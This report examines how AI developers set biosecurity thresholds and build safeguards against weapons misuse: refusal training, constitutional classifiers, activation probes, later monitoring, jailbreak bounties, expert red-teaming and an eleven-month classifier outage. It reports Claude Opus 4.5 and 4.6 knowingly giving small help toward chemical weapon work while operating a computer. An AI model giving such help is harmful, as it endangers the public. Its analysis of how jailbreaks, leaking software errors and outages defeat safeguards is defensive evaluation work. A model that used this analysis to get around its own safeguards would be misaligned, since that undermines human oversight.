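The table shows the main decisions. "Expanded" means that Anthropic also restricts advanced biology research that could serve harmful as well as beneficial purposes.

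| Model | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3 activated, threshold undetermined | Need for the next safety level ruled out |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) and GPT-5 (August 2025) | Treated as High | Below Critical |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | CBRN uplift level 1 not reached | No separate threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not crossed; expanded safeguards on Fable 5 |
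| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (July 2026) | Treated as High | Below Critical |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not crossed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not crossed; expanded safeguards on Fable 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not crossed; expanded safeguards |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) and Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) | Treated as CB-1 | CB-2 not crossed |
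| GPT-Rosalind-6 (October 2026) | High | Below Critical |

Anthropic has in effect created a level between CB-1 and CB-2. Some models get expanded safeguards without having crossed CB-2, but neither threshold specifies when a model should get them. The company decides by comparing each model with earlier ones, and its published comparisons are hard to reconcile. In its October summaries, Anthropic (2026) estimates that Sonnet 5.5 is similar to or below Opus 5 in its ability to help with novel weapons. But it also places Haiku 5.5 "below" Opus 5 and "well below" a group that includes Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5. The ranking matters because Sonnet 5.5 got the narrower safeguards Anthropic had used for Opus 5.

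OpenAI has also begun to rely on expert judgement about new ideas for weapons. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it asked two leading pandemic scientists to see what a version without guardrails would suggest in response to short, open-ended prompts. They found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats, according to system card passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). Anthropic's red-teamers had found a similar weakness in the Mythos models. The weakness is more likely to be real because separate groups found it, but both companies now depend heavily on it, and a better model could overcome it.

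GPT-6.2 also attempted weeks of simulated laboratory work, in which it had to design an experiment, operate instruments and recover from mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so even a very high score will not by itself change the model's classification.

### The case for precaution and its cost

For known weapons, it seems right to apply safeguards before there is proof that a model has crossed the threshold. The trials that could provide proof end after the next model has appeared, and the strongest proof would be an attack. Applying safeguards early also gives a developer time to find faults in them while the danger is probably still modest. Safeguards sometimes block legitimate users' harmless requests, but a developer can correct that more easily than it can undo the release of a dangerous model.

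Precaution also makes the original commitment harder to check. When a developer declares that a model has crossed the threshold, outsiders can ask what evidence persuaded it and whether the promised safeguards were ready by that date. They have no finding or date to examine if the developer only treats the model as though it had crossed. More than a year after Opus 4, Anthropic still calls it difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes CB-1. The company may be honest about this, but outsiders cannot tell what evidence would settle the question.

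Anthropic says in the Mythos 5 card that it may analyse a threshold in less detail if it already has the necessary safeguards, because the answer then matters less to its overall assessment of risk. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves less evidence for anyone who later wants to know when the danger began, or whether the company could justify removing the safeguards.

Some promises also depend on a model formally reaching a level. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that in 2023 the company promised to define ASL-4, its next safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, its policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4, yet the company announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated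 and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Even so, readers of the 2025 policy could not check Anthropic's claim about Opus 4 against a published definition of ASL-4.

For known weapons, an auditor can avoid much of this problem by examining the safeguards directly, since the developer already accepts that it needs them. That doesn't work for novel weapons, where the developer mainly claims that the model has not crossed the threshold. A numerical mark set in advance would help, and Anthropic has one for a different danger. It thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score 85 percent on a set of real engineering problems, and Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 percent. Anthropic has published no comparable mark for the weaknesses that keep its models below CB-2, so outsiders can't tell how much better a model's ideas and judgement would have to be before Anthropic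 changed its decision.

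## The safeguards between a user and dangerous advice

Safeguards have to stop determined users from getting dangerous advice while still letting the model answer everyone else. No single measure does this reliably, so developers use several in sequence. Suppose someone with no training asks a chatbot how to make a known biological weapon. The model may refuse. A separate classifier may block the question or cut off the answer. If the user gets an answer anyway, the developer may find the conversation later and close the account.

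Imperfect layers of safeguards protect best when they fail for different reasons, according to *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Two layers that each miss one dangerous request in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same requests.

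### Refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse in roughly two steps. First, they train it to imitate good responses, including refusals, to example requests. Then people, or another AI system working from written principles, compare different answers to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely.

Refusal is part of the model's own behaviour, so it can depend on everything in the conversation so far. The model can also decline the dangerous part of a request and answer the rest. After training, refusal adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but the model also refuses some harmless questions.

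Jailbreaks remain the main weakness of refusal training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 5,681 attempts to get information about chemical weapons, and refusal training alone stopped only 14 percent of them. The researchers built this set from jailbreaks and dropped any that failed even on a model without refusal training. The model would have refused a far larger share of plain requests, but a determined actor would also use jailbreaks.

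Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) likewise concluded that widely known jailbreaks could get around the refusals of most current models across the industry, and that without classifiers an attacker could fairly easily get persistent help. It still listed no real-time classifiers among the protections for Anthropic's weaker models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, because the company thought those models could add little to an attacker's chances.

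### Refusals when the model operates a computer

Another finding from February 2026 suggests that refusals learned in conversation may not carry over fully to other kinds of work. According to NDTV, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 in graphical interfaces, where a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The company found them more open to misuse than it had expected from a well-trained model. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, the cases included "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward chemical weapon development".

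The models helped "in small ways", which may not bring anyone much closer to a weapon. But they apparently recognised what the help was for, so misunderstanding the task was not the only problem.

One plausible explanation is that a model learns to refuse mainly from written requests and answers. In computer use, a task becomes a long series of small actions, such as opening a page or filling in a form, and few resemble the requests the model learned to refuse. Sharma and colleagues found a similar problem in early experiments. They trained a model to resist attacks that had succeeded against it, but the improvement did not reliably carry over from ordinary text to computer code.

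A developer therefore can't assume that a model that refuses in a chat window will also refuse when it controls a computer. Classifiers may not fully make up for missing refusals, because Sharma and colleagues tested theirs on a chatbot and left open how well they would work elsewhere. Developers need to test both the model's refusals and the classifiers for each new way of using the model.

### Turning written rules into a classifier

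A classifier does only one job, so a developer can train and replace it without altering the main model. Anthropic calls its version a constitutional classifier because it starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the system should allow and block. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and household products but forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

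Real conversations about making weapons are rare, so Sharma and colleagues had language models write the training examples. A model without refusal training invented requests for each category in the constitution and then wrote both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. The researchers had the examples translated, reworded and combined with known jailbreaks, and an automated system wrote further attacks. They also added ordinary harmless text so that the classifier would learn not to flag it.

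If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. The permitted categories are as important as the forbidden ones, because without examples of legitimate chemistry, a classifier might learn to block the whole subject.

The 2025 design has two classifiers. The input classifier scores the user's request before the model answers, and the system blocks the request if the score passes a threshold. This catches many requests that the model would have answered despite its refusal training.

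The output classifier deals with requests whose purpose becomes clear only from the answer. Users see the answer as the model writes it, so the classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer, but the user keeps the text that has already appeared.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each part contributed, using a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break the system. About one in seven prompts succeeded against a model with refusal training alone. Adding the input classifier cut this to one in 50, and then adding the output classifier cut it to one in 200. Even the one-in-seven figure was low because people had often reworded their questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful.

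An early prototype of the safeguard refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which would make a commercial product almost unusable. An improved version, aimed at chemical weapons, used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. It raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

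The 0.38 figure is rough because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. It also depends on how much the rules cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the full range of CBRN weapons, the system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

### Ten malicious conversations in ten million

Even a false-alarm rate well below 1 percent can produce far more false alarms than correct flags when malicious conversations are rare. Suppose that 10 million conversations include ten from people who want to make a weapon, and that a filter catches 99 percent of malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent ones. The filter would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent conversations, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct.

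The filter already catches almost all malicious conversations, so catching more would barely change this ratio. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but a filter with a tenth as many false alarms would still flag about 1,000 innocent conversations for ten malicious ones.

A developer that closed every flagged account would punish about a thousand innocent people for each guilty one. Reading every flagged conversation, at five minutes each, would take staff more than 800 hours. A second, more careful check can make the problem manageable. In the table, the second check catches 95 percent of the malicious conversations that reach it and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent ones.

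| | Malicious | Innocent | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the filter | 9.9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 9.4 | about 100 | about 1 in 12 |

Staff could now read what remains in about nine hours. The second check can also be slow and expensive, because it runs on about 10,000 conversations instead of 10 million.

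The second check also clears some dangerous conversations, so the expected number caught falls from 9.9 to 9.4. A developer can offset this by making the first filter more sensitive, since a false alarm at that stage only leads to another check. The example is optimistic about how many false alarms the second check removes. Innocent conversations that one filter wrongly flags tend to resemble dangerous ones, so another filter is more likely than average to flag them too.

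False alarms also fall unevenly on users. If biologists and chemists had 100,000 of the 10 million conversations but received 8,000 of the 10,000 false alarms, the filter would flag 8 percent of their conversations and only about 0.02 percent of everyone else's. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false alarms was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. A filter with a low average rate can therefore still seriously obstruct the scientists who most need the model, which is why developers exempt some of them.

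### The 2026 system

Anthropic's newer system applies this kind of staging to live conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built it in three steps.

They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the question. "Leave it to stand overnight" is harmless advice about cold coffee but may not be in an answer about a weapon, and a classifier given only the answer can't tell the difference. Having both also seems to help innocent users, since the share of traffic refused fell from 0.073 to 0.038 percent. However, the exchange classifier used a larger model to score answers, which increased the computation needed for screening by half.

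To reduce that cost, they put a smaller classifier in front. It scored every exchange and passed about 10 percent of them to a stronger classifier, which made the final decision. If checking one exchange with the stronger classifier costs one unit, the smaller one costs about a third of a unit. The average cost per exchange is then:

**1/3 + (0.10 × 1) = 0.43**

The small classifier uses more than three-quarters of this compute because it runs on everything, so the best way to save more was to make this first check need less compute.

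They did this with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal states. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation (*a*) by a weight learned in training (*w*) and adds the results to a constant (*b*):

**score = (w₁ × a₁) + (w₂ × a₂) + … + b**

A high score means the activations resemble those the model produces in harmful exchanges. Calculating the score takes very little computation because the main model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

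Training the probe was harder than applying it. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score an answer before it is finished. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same sentence, and ordinary training would push the probe to rate that sentence as 50 percent likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest, so it could rate a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one alarming word would not stop an answer.

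In the finished system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55 percent and the classifier 45 percent. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5 percent of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05 percent of all exchanges for refusal. The full system therefore cleared more than 99 percent of the exchanges that the probe passed on.

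The table compares the stages of development. The cost column counts only the screening, not the main model.

| Design | Cost of screening (older design = 100) | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

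The new system's main advantage is that it uses less compute. Anthropic's post about it, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, also reports an 87 percent drop in refusals of harmless requests. That figure compares the new rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025 on a different classifier. Compared with the 0.073 percent in the table, the drop is about 32 percent, and two of the intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. The probe alone also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the new system may not have made things much easier for scientists.

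Anthropic says its classifiers add about 1 percent to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4 traffic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that classifiers came close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models. Both figures can be right, since the same classifier makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheaper model. OpenAI has said that safety reasoning used as much as 16 percent of total computing power in some launches, but that figure covers every kind of harm, not just weapons.

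### Review after the conversation

Classifiers that run during a conversation have to be fast, and they judge one exchange at a time. Making a weapon would probably take months, and Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers in that time, many of which might look ordinary by themselves. A later review can look for a pattern across the whole conversation, or across several by the same user. It can also use a slower and stronger model, because nobody is waiting for a reply.

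Reviewing a conversation later can only limit further help and show the developer where its other safeguards failed, because the user already has the answer. If staff confirm that a user is seeking a weapon, they can close the account and, in a serious case, contact the police. They can also use the conversation to train the classifiers to catch the same approach. The Frontier Model Forum warns that it is hard to define a suspicious pattern without invading users' privacy or catching legitimate researchers. The base-rate problem applies here too, and it does much more harm to innocent people, who could lose an account or face an investigation rather than lose one answer.

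Anthropic has put less effort into later monitoring than it first planned. In May 2025 it described this monitoring as a way to find jailbreaks in real use and measure how often people discovered them. By February 2026 it had "de-emphasized" the monitoring because the results had not led to enough useful action. It still monitors customers who are exempt from the classifiers, and it pays outside firms to search the internet, including hidden forums, for jailbreaks and stolen access to exempt accounts.

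When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it chooses a response based on how widely known and effective the jailbreak is, what a fix would cost, and how much the fix would affect legitimate users. In February, it said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since it introduced its stronger classifiers in May 2025. It also said that fixing the ones testers had reported privately had taken longer than it hoped.

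The decision to reduce monitoring makes the first of these statements weaker evidence. An attacker with a working jailbreak has no reason to publish it, and the most direct way for Anthropic to find one is to look for successful attacks in its own traffic. Searching forums is a poor substitute, because Anthropic says it can't tell whether finding no jailbreaks in private forums means that none exist or that its searchers failed to get in.

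### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also screens conversations in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology, and if it does, a classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a harmful exchange, whatever the subject.

OpenAI's first stage only has to recognise a topic, which is easier than recognising a bad intention, so it should miss little that is openly about biology. But it also sends harmless questions, such as students' homework about cells, to the second stage. How much work this creates for the second stage depends on how much of the traffic is about biology. If that were 3 percent, OpenAI's first stage would pass on fewer conversations than Anthropic's probe, which passed on 5.5 percent.

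Less detail is available about Google DeepMind. The Frontier Model Forum reported in July 2025 that all its members' safety frameworks included refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers, but only some mentioned custom-trained classifiers or a search for suspicious patterns over time. The Forum also said the frameworks did not specify which techniques suited biological risks. The frameworks therefore give no basis for comparing Google DeepMind's false-alarm rate or costs with Anthropic's.

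Amodei worries that a company could save money by dropping its classifiers, which would put pressure on others to do the same. When he wrote his essay, some companies had no classifiers, and he knew of no rule requiring the others to keep theirs. Falling computing costs weaken this incentive, but a company would still have another reason to drop its classifiers, because their false alarms annoy scientists.

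### Conversations that bypass the classifiers

Even a very accurate classifier protects only the conversations that pass through it. During tests of the 2025 system, a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak but had actually benefited from this error. Cunningham and colleagues later concluded that such faults can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak, so developers have to test the whole system, not just the classifier.

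In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a much larger failure. Its biological classifiers had not been running on 133 million chats by contractors over eleven months, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the gap earlier. It retrospectively raised its risk rating for known weapons, though to no higher than "low".

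Contractors are a much smaller and more identifiable group than the public, so the gap was less dangerous than the same failure on Claude.ai would have been. But it should have been easy to detect. Flagging even 0.05 percent of those chats would have produced about 66,000 flags, nearly all of them false alarms, so a complete absence of flags would have been a clear sign that the classifiers were off.

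Anthropic's February report described a check for missing protection, in which the company sent the same test prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google to confirm that all three blocked the same content. The gap must already have been open by then, because Anthropic introduced these classifiers in May 2025 and disclosed the eleven-month failure in August 2026. The check covered only those three services, so it couldn't reveal a gap in a route to the model that nobody had thought to test.

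## Testing whether determined users fail

Karnofsky's commitment lets a developer deploy a dangerous model only if a determined actor would reliably fail to get weapons advice from it. Because no safeguard stops every attempt, a developer testing whether it meets the commitment has to decide which attacker must fail, how long the attacker may keep trying, and how good the advice must be for an attempt to count as a success.

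### Which attacker, and how many attempts

The novice described in the companies' thresholds knows little about weapons but may be good at jailbreaking, or can copy a method from someone who is. A test that recruits only amateur jailbreakers will therefore make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Anthropic's classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, according to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%* (2026). That is a large improvement, but a determined actor will try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

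**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 4.4% | 36% | 99% | over 99.9% |

As with attempts in the laboratory, real attempts aren't independent, and someone who learns from each failure will do better than the formula predicts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives a measured figure for prompt injection, a different kind of attack, which hides instructions in material the model reads. Skilled attackers got past the safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Under the formula, that corresponds to a success rate of about 7 percent per attempt, so the same safeguard can look strong or weak depending on which figure a developer publishes.

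Testers also need to define how good the extracted help must be to count, since a jailbroken model may give a vague, incomplete or wrong answer. Sharma and colleagues, who built Anthropic's first classifiers, looked for answers to most of their test questions that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's. Other testers can use a different standard. When Anthropic proposed a severity scale for attacks on its cyber safeguards, it pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is.

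In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that their safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Under this standard, a safeguard may fail occasionally as long as the developer repairs it before anyone can exploit the failure much. Karnofsky's wording, read literally, is stricter. Anthropic's version is closer to what current safeguards can achieve, but meeting it depends partly on how quickly developers repair failures.

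### One answer or months of help

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute describes these as methods that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. He compares such a method to a recipe for repeatedly getting accurate, harmful information, unlike a trick that produces one toxic sentence.

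Anthropic expects a novice to need help for months, so it prioritizes jailbreaks that work on most questions in the subject and leave the answers specific and correct. A jailbreak with only one of these properties is much less useful for a long project.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a novice needs 40 answers and a jailbreak weakens the model enough that each answer has a 10 percent chance of containing a serious error. The chance that all 40 are sound is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. If the jailbreak leaves only a 1 percent chance of error per answer, that rises to 67 percent. A novice might catch some of the errors, but the trials of written plans and laboratory work suggest that novices are bad at this. Anthropic says most of the jailbreaks it knows of seem to weaken the model, sometimes substantially, though it has done only limited testing.

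Anthropic admits that it isn't sure about its central assumption, that a user would need sustained help. A user might get a detailed plan in a single session and then carry it out without further help. Anthropic thinks sustained help is far more useful to someone with months to spend, and it designs its classifiers to block brief help as well, but it is less confident in its safeguards if short conversations are enough.

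In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that an attacker may be stuck at only one or a few points, and that a single conversation could get them past those points. The strength of this objection depends on the user. A complete novice needs help at every step and so would need a universal jailbreak or something close to it, but a trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge might need only one good answer. Tests that count only universal jailbreaks are therefore a reasonable measure of protection against novices, but they don't adequately measure protection against people who already have most of the skills.

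### Bounties and a public challenge

Sharma and colleagues describe Anthropic's first large test, a closed programme in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months trying to find one jailbreak that would extract detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. None of them succeeded. But they were attacking an early prototype that refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic. That high refusal rate made the prototype much harder to get past, and would also have made it very hard to sell.

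In February 2025 the company put a more usable version online for about a week and invited the public to attack it. Some 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four passed every level, at least one with a universal jailbreak. Attackers spent a similar number of hours on the two tests, so the looser safeguard probably explains much of the difference in results, though a larger and more varied group of attackers may also have contributed.

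Since May 2025 Anthropic has run a bounty through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside security researchers. Approved participants sign a confidentiality agreement and get free access to a model protected by the classifiers. They try to extract answers to eight harmful biological questions, and Anthropic uses an automated check to rate how informative the answers are. It pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller sums for partial ones, which keeps people interested when they can't win the main prize. On average, more than 100 people a month have taken part. Anthropic also runs a dedicated bounty before major changes to the classifiers.

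Participants in the continuing bounty have found jailbreaks, and so have outside specialists during testing. By February 2026 Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent of them.

OpenAI has offered similar prizes. In 2025, it promised $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical questions. Nine good answers would not have won that prize but could still help an attacker a great deal, so an unclaimed prize would be weak evidence that the safeguards had held.

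Bounty results can overstate or understate how easily real attackers would succeed. Bounty hunters have an easier job because they can experiment openly, without fear that the company will close their accounts or call the police. But someone who finds a jailbreak worth more than $45,000 has a reason to sell it elsewhere. Anthropic watches black markets partly for this reason and says that evidence of higher prices would cast doubt on the bounty. The automated check can also misjudge an answer that is informative but wrong, or one that is short but exactly what an attacker needs.

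### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak, which is useful to know even when the safeguards fail. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

The time needed to get past safeguards has risen sharply for the best-protected models. Davies reported in December 2025 that it rose from ten minutes to seven hours for some models released about six months apart. This 42-fold increase matches the "roughly 40-fold improvement" in the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

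This progress is uneven. Davies put the time needed to get help with biological misuse at about five hours, but only ten minutes for other harmful content. The UK AI Security Institute likewise reports longer attacks only for the models with the strongest safeguards and for certain kinds of request. Across the models that Davies compared, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The institute thinks the rest is usually explained by how much effort and money a company puts into its defences, so a buyer can't assume that a more capable model has better safeguards.

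An outsider might need longer than the institute's specialists. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that the company showed government testers the classifiers' scores, which ordinary users never see, and was in daily contact with them at critical times. (CAISI is the institute's American counterpart.) This access helps testers find more faults, but it makes their times a poor estimate of how long an attacker working alone would need.

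Still, seven hours is one working day, and Karnofsky's imagined attacker has six months. Even if an outsider with the right skills took 20 times as long as the institute, that would be 140 hours, or less than a month of full-time work. The measured times don't support the claim that a determined and skilled person reliably fails. They do suggest that someone without those skills would find it hard, and that a developer can make the work take much longer by investing in safeguards.

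Expert time also measures only how hard it is to find a jailbreak the first time. Once someone shares it, the next user may need only minutes. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers had such a tool, hours of human work would no longer be a good measure of protection.

### What a clean record proves

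Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts on a new safeguard and all of them fail. The true success rate may still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to appear in 300 tries. To find the highest rate that fits the result, a statistician looks for the value of *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5 percent of the time:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01**

If about 300 attempts in a row fail, testers can be 95 percent confident that the success rate is below about 1 percent per attempt. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 failures in a row.

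If the chance of success per attempt is at the 1 percent limit, a user who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, as the earlier table shows. So a safeguard could block all 300 test attempts and still be one that a patient user would probably beat.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but 300 prompts from five people who share ideas are not. Counting people is usually more sensible. If the 183 participants in Anthropic's closed programme had worked separately, their failure would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.6 percent, or 16 in 1,000, among similar people making a similar effort.

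Attackers weaken the inference further because they are not a random sample. They choose their methods after seeing what failed, and they can wait for a new product or a faulty update. They also share methods that work. Among 1,000 attackers who each have a 1 percent chance of success, about ten would succeed if they never communicated, but nearly 1,000 could if the first to succeed published the method. A statistical limit therefore applies only to the people, methods and version of the safeguard in the test.

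Finding a jailbreak can be more informative than another month without one, because the developer learns of a fault to repair and gets some idea of how much work it took to find. A month without discoveries could mean that the safeguard has become stronger, or that the people attacking it have run out of ideas or lost interest, so Anthropic tracks how many participants remain active.

### From test results to a risk rating

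No developer claims that its safeguards are unbreakable, so each needs to argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. Anthropic's February report makes this argument in unusual detail. It begins with the attack the company considers most likely, in which someone finds a highly effective universal jailbreak through an ordinary internet search and uses it for months.

In 2025 Anthropic predicted that such jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. Their availability depends on how often they appear and how long they last. If they never overlap:

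**share of days exposed = jailbreaks per year × days each one lasts ÷ 365**

As a hypothetical example, six public jailbreaks a year that each worked for a week would leave the model exposed for 42 days, or about one day in nine. If each took a month to fix, the model would be exposed for about 180 days, nearly half the year. Slow repairs also add to the harm by making each period of access longer. A project that needs help over several months would be interrupted if access ended after a week, whereas a month of access might cover its hardest stage.

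By February Anthropic still knew of no public universal jailbreak, which was better than it had predicted, but its repairs had been slow. In October 2024 it had planned to respond rapidly to each new jailbreak by retraining its classifiers and checking them against it, and to adjust the model's instructions as a stopgap if it couldn't fix the problem at once. In the February report Anthropic promised to shorten its repair times and return to the subject in the next report, but it didn't say what those times were, so outsiders can't work out how long a jailbreak would have stayed usable if its finder had published it instead of claiming the bounty.

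Anthropic also considers less likely routes. An attacker might discover a universal jailbreak privately, but Anthropic says that extensive testing has found only a limited number and that many rely on overlapping weaknesses, so fixing one may also block others that nobody has reported. An attacker might also buy one, but the seller would have to avoid customers who would turn it in to Anthropic for the reward, and the buyer would risk detection. Anthropic treats misuse of a trusted customer's access and theft of the model's weights as separate routes and considers both unlikely.

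The claim about private jailbreaks depends on how many remain undiscovered. This can be estimated by comparing the jailbreaks that two independent teams find. If each team finds ten and eight are the same, the total is probably about 10 × 10 ÷ 8, or 12 to 13, and few remain. If only one is the same, the estimate rises to 100. The method tends to underestimate the total because it falsely assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find. Even so, it would be more informative than the word "limited". Anthropic's public argument doesn't include the counts needed for this calculation.

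Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's August report as showing that the UK institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources, and he doubts that even the institute is near the limit of what is possible. If one team regularly finds faults that the others miss, a better-funded or luckier team could probably find more. One of Anthropic's published goals is for its own testers to outperform everyone in the bounty programme combined. That would be real progress, but the institute's results suggest that outperforming the bounty programme is not a demanding standard.

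In February Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known weapons was "very low but not negligible", and that its safeguards met the standard it recommends to the industry. To its credit, the company lets readers inspect its reasoning and lists developments that would make it reconsider, such as new evidence about how long an attacker needs access. But the rating combines several judgements about things no test has measured, including how many people would try, how far jailbreaks weaken the model and how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered. The bounties and expert tests mostly show whether someone can break the classifiers and provide little evidence about the other steps.

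### Eleven months without the classifiers

The February argument also assumed that the classifiers were running. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that if they were down and the model answered harmful questions, it would treat that period as somewhat like one with a universal jailbreak available, "although worse". It expected such events to be rare, but one had already been under way for about nine months.

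A gap disclosed in August 2026 left 133 million chats on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms without the blocking classifiers for biology between May 2025 and April 2026. On these platforms, contractors talk to models and rate their answers so that the company can improve the models. The Next Web, drawing on the August risk report, reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use caused the gap. It switched off logging as well as blocking, so nothing the classifiers would have flagged reached a reviewer.

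Outside vendors had hired and vetted the contractors. According to Anthropic, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", the relatively unskilled attackers covered by its lower threshold. The great majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate prepared answers. The company thinks an attacker could probably have been hired by one of the vendors during this period, for instance as a red-teamer, whose work involves asking for forbidden things.

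After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming exercises and 62 did not. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations that could have served good or bad purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.

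Anthropic therefore considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real danger. It reasons partly that most conversations were short, while serious help with a weapon would, as ai.rud.is summarises the argument, take repeated exchanges over weeks. Contractors also had no classifiers to evade, so they had less reason to disguise a dangerous request, which should have made such requests easier to find afterwards.

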